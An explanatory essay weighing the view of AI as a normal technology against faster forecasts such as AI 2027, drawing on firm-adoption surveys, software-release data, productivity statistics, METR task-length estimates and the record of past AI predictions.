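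The most detailed reply came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander and other members argued that people had adopted chatbots unusually fast, often without their employers' permission. They also thought the comparison with electricity would fail once AI systems could work like people. A firm doesn't have to redesign itself before hiring a capable employee, and a machine that learned a job the way an employee does might fit in as easily.

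Slow adoption elsewhere may also do little to slow AI research, because the companies that build the systems can use them at once. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that researchers need experience from real use to make systems reliable. Self-driving cars, for example, needed many years of driving in actual traffic. Their argument is convincing for cars and hospitals but less so for writing code, because a computer can often test code by running it.

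The two sides later wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it reaches what they call strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether and when such systems will exist. The history of slow adoption can help predict what happens before then, but it can't settle that question.

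### What the data on use show

Adoption figures fit the normal view quite well. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share that said they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to two August 2026 sources, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. At that pace, about six percentage points a year, AI would take nearly five years to reach half of all firms. An earlier, narrower question gave 3.7 percent in September 2023, but the wording has changed, so that figure isn't comparable with the later ones. Most firms are very small, so the share of workers whose employers use AI is probably higher.

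Software development should show the effects early, since programmers took up AI quickly and can check much of its work. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

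A simple calculation shows how those numbers can be consistent. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the time needed to produce a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77 percent of what it was, so the same team can produce 30 percent more releases. The 36 percent is only illustrative, but the result is the kind of bottleneck that Aghion and his colleagues describe. Downloads are a separate problem, because if people have no more time for new software, another thousand apps may mostly take users from one another.

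National statistics are less informative. Output per hour in American businesses grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and roughly 2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. The pandemic disrupted the later period, the figures are revised many times, and half a percentage point is well within the range of past swings. Growth was close to 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, as the internet spread. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that official figures understate productivity when a new technology is starting to spread, because firms spend heavily on training and reorganisation that statisticians don't count as output. That may be happening now, but the theory makes weak figures hard to interpret, because they could result from either a slow start or a failure.

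Capabilities have risen much faster than any of this. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a steadier rise. According to Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the best score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, after progress sped up earlier that year. This is a faster trend rather than a jump of the kind AI Impacts looked for.

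METR's tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Many jobs have neither, so a model that can complete METR tasks that take people 16 hours may still fail to run a small office for a day.

Narayanan and Kapoor's stages imply that capability will progress quickly while output progresses slowly. The AI Futures Project also expects AI to look fairly normal until it can automate most research, so the same figures hardly count against its view. A better test would be whether the gap between capability and output narrows as systems improve. If models could soon do every part of a release, including testing, design and talking to customers, releases should start to rise as fast as code. If releases stayed at 30 percent for several more years while test scores kept climbing, the normal view would look much stronger.

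### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when AI will match people differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026, based on surveys from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Multiplying 80 percent by one half gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, so quoting 2050 as the experts' best guess overstates their confidence.

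The AI Futures Project expects much faster change. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI matches the best human programmers in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. The December 2025 version of the group's model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier version did. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

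Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much more demanding than automating coding. Wording alone can also have a large effect on forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although anything that could do every task could presumably do every job.

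Past forecasts give reasons to distrust both groups. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts.

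More recently, cautious forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on specific tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

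Predictions about jobs have tended to overestimate how quickly AI would replace workers. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Software did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals still had too few radiologists nearly a decade later. Reading images is only part of the job, and somebody has to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

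These are only a few cases, but the errors fit Narayanan and Kapoor's stages. Forecasters have recently expected high test scores too late and large changes in employment too early. Someone who corrected for both errors would expect AI to be able to do most research tasks sooner, but would be slower to assume that living conditions will change soon afterwards.
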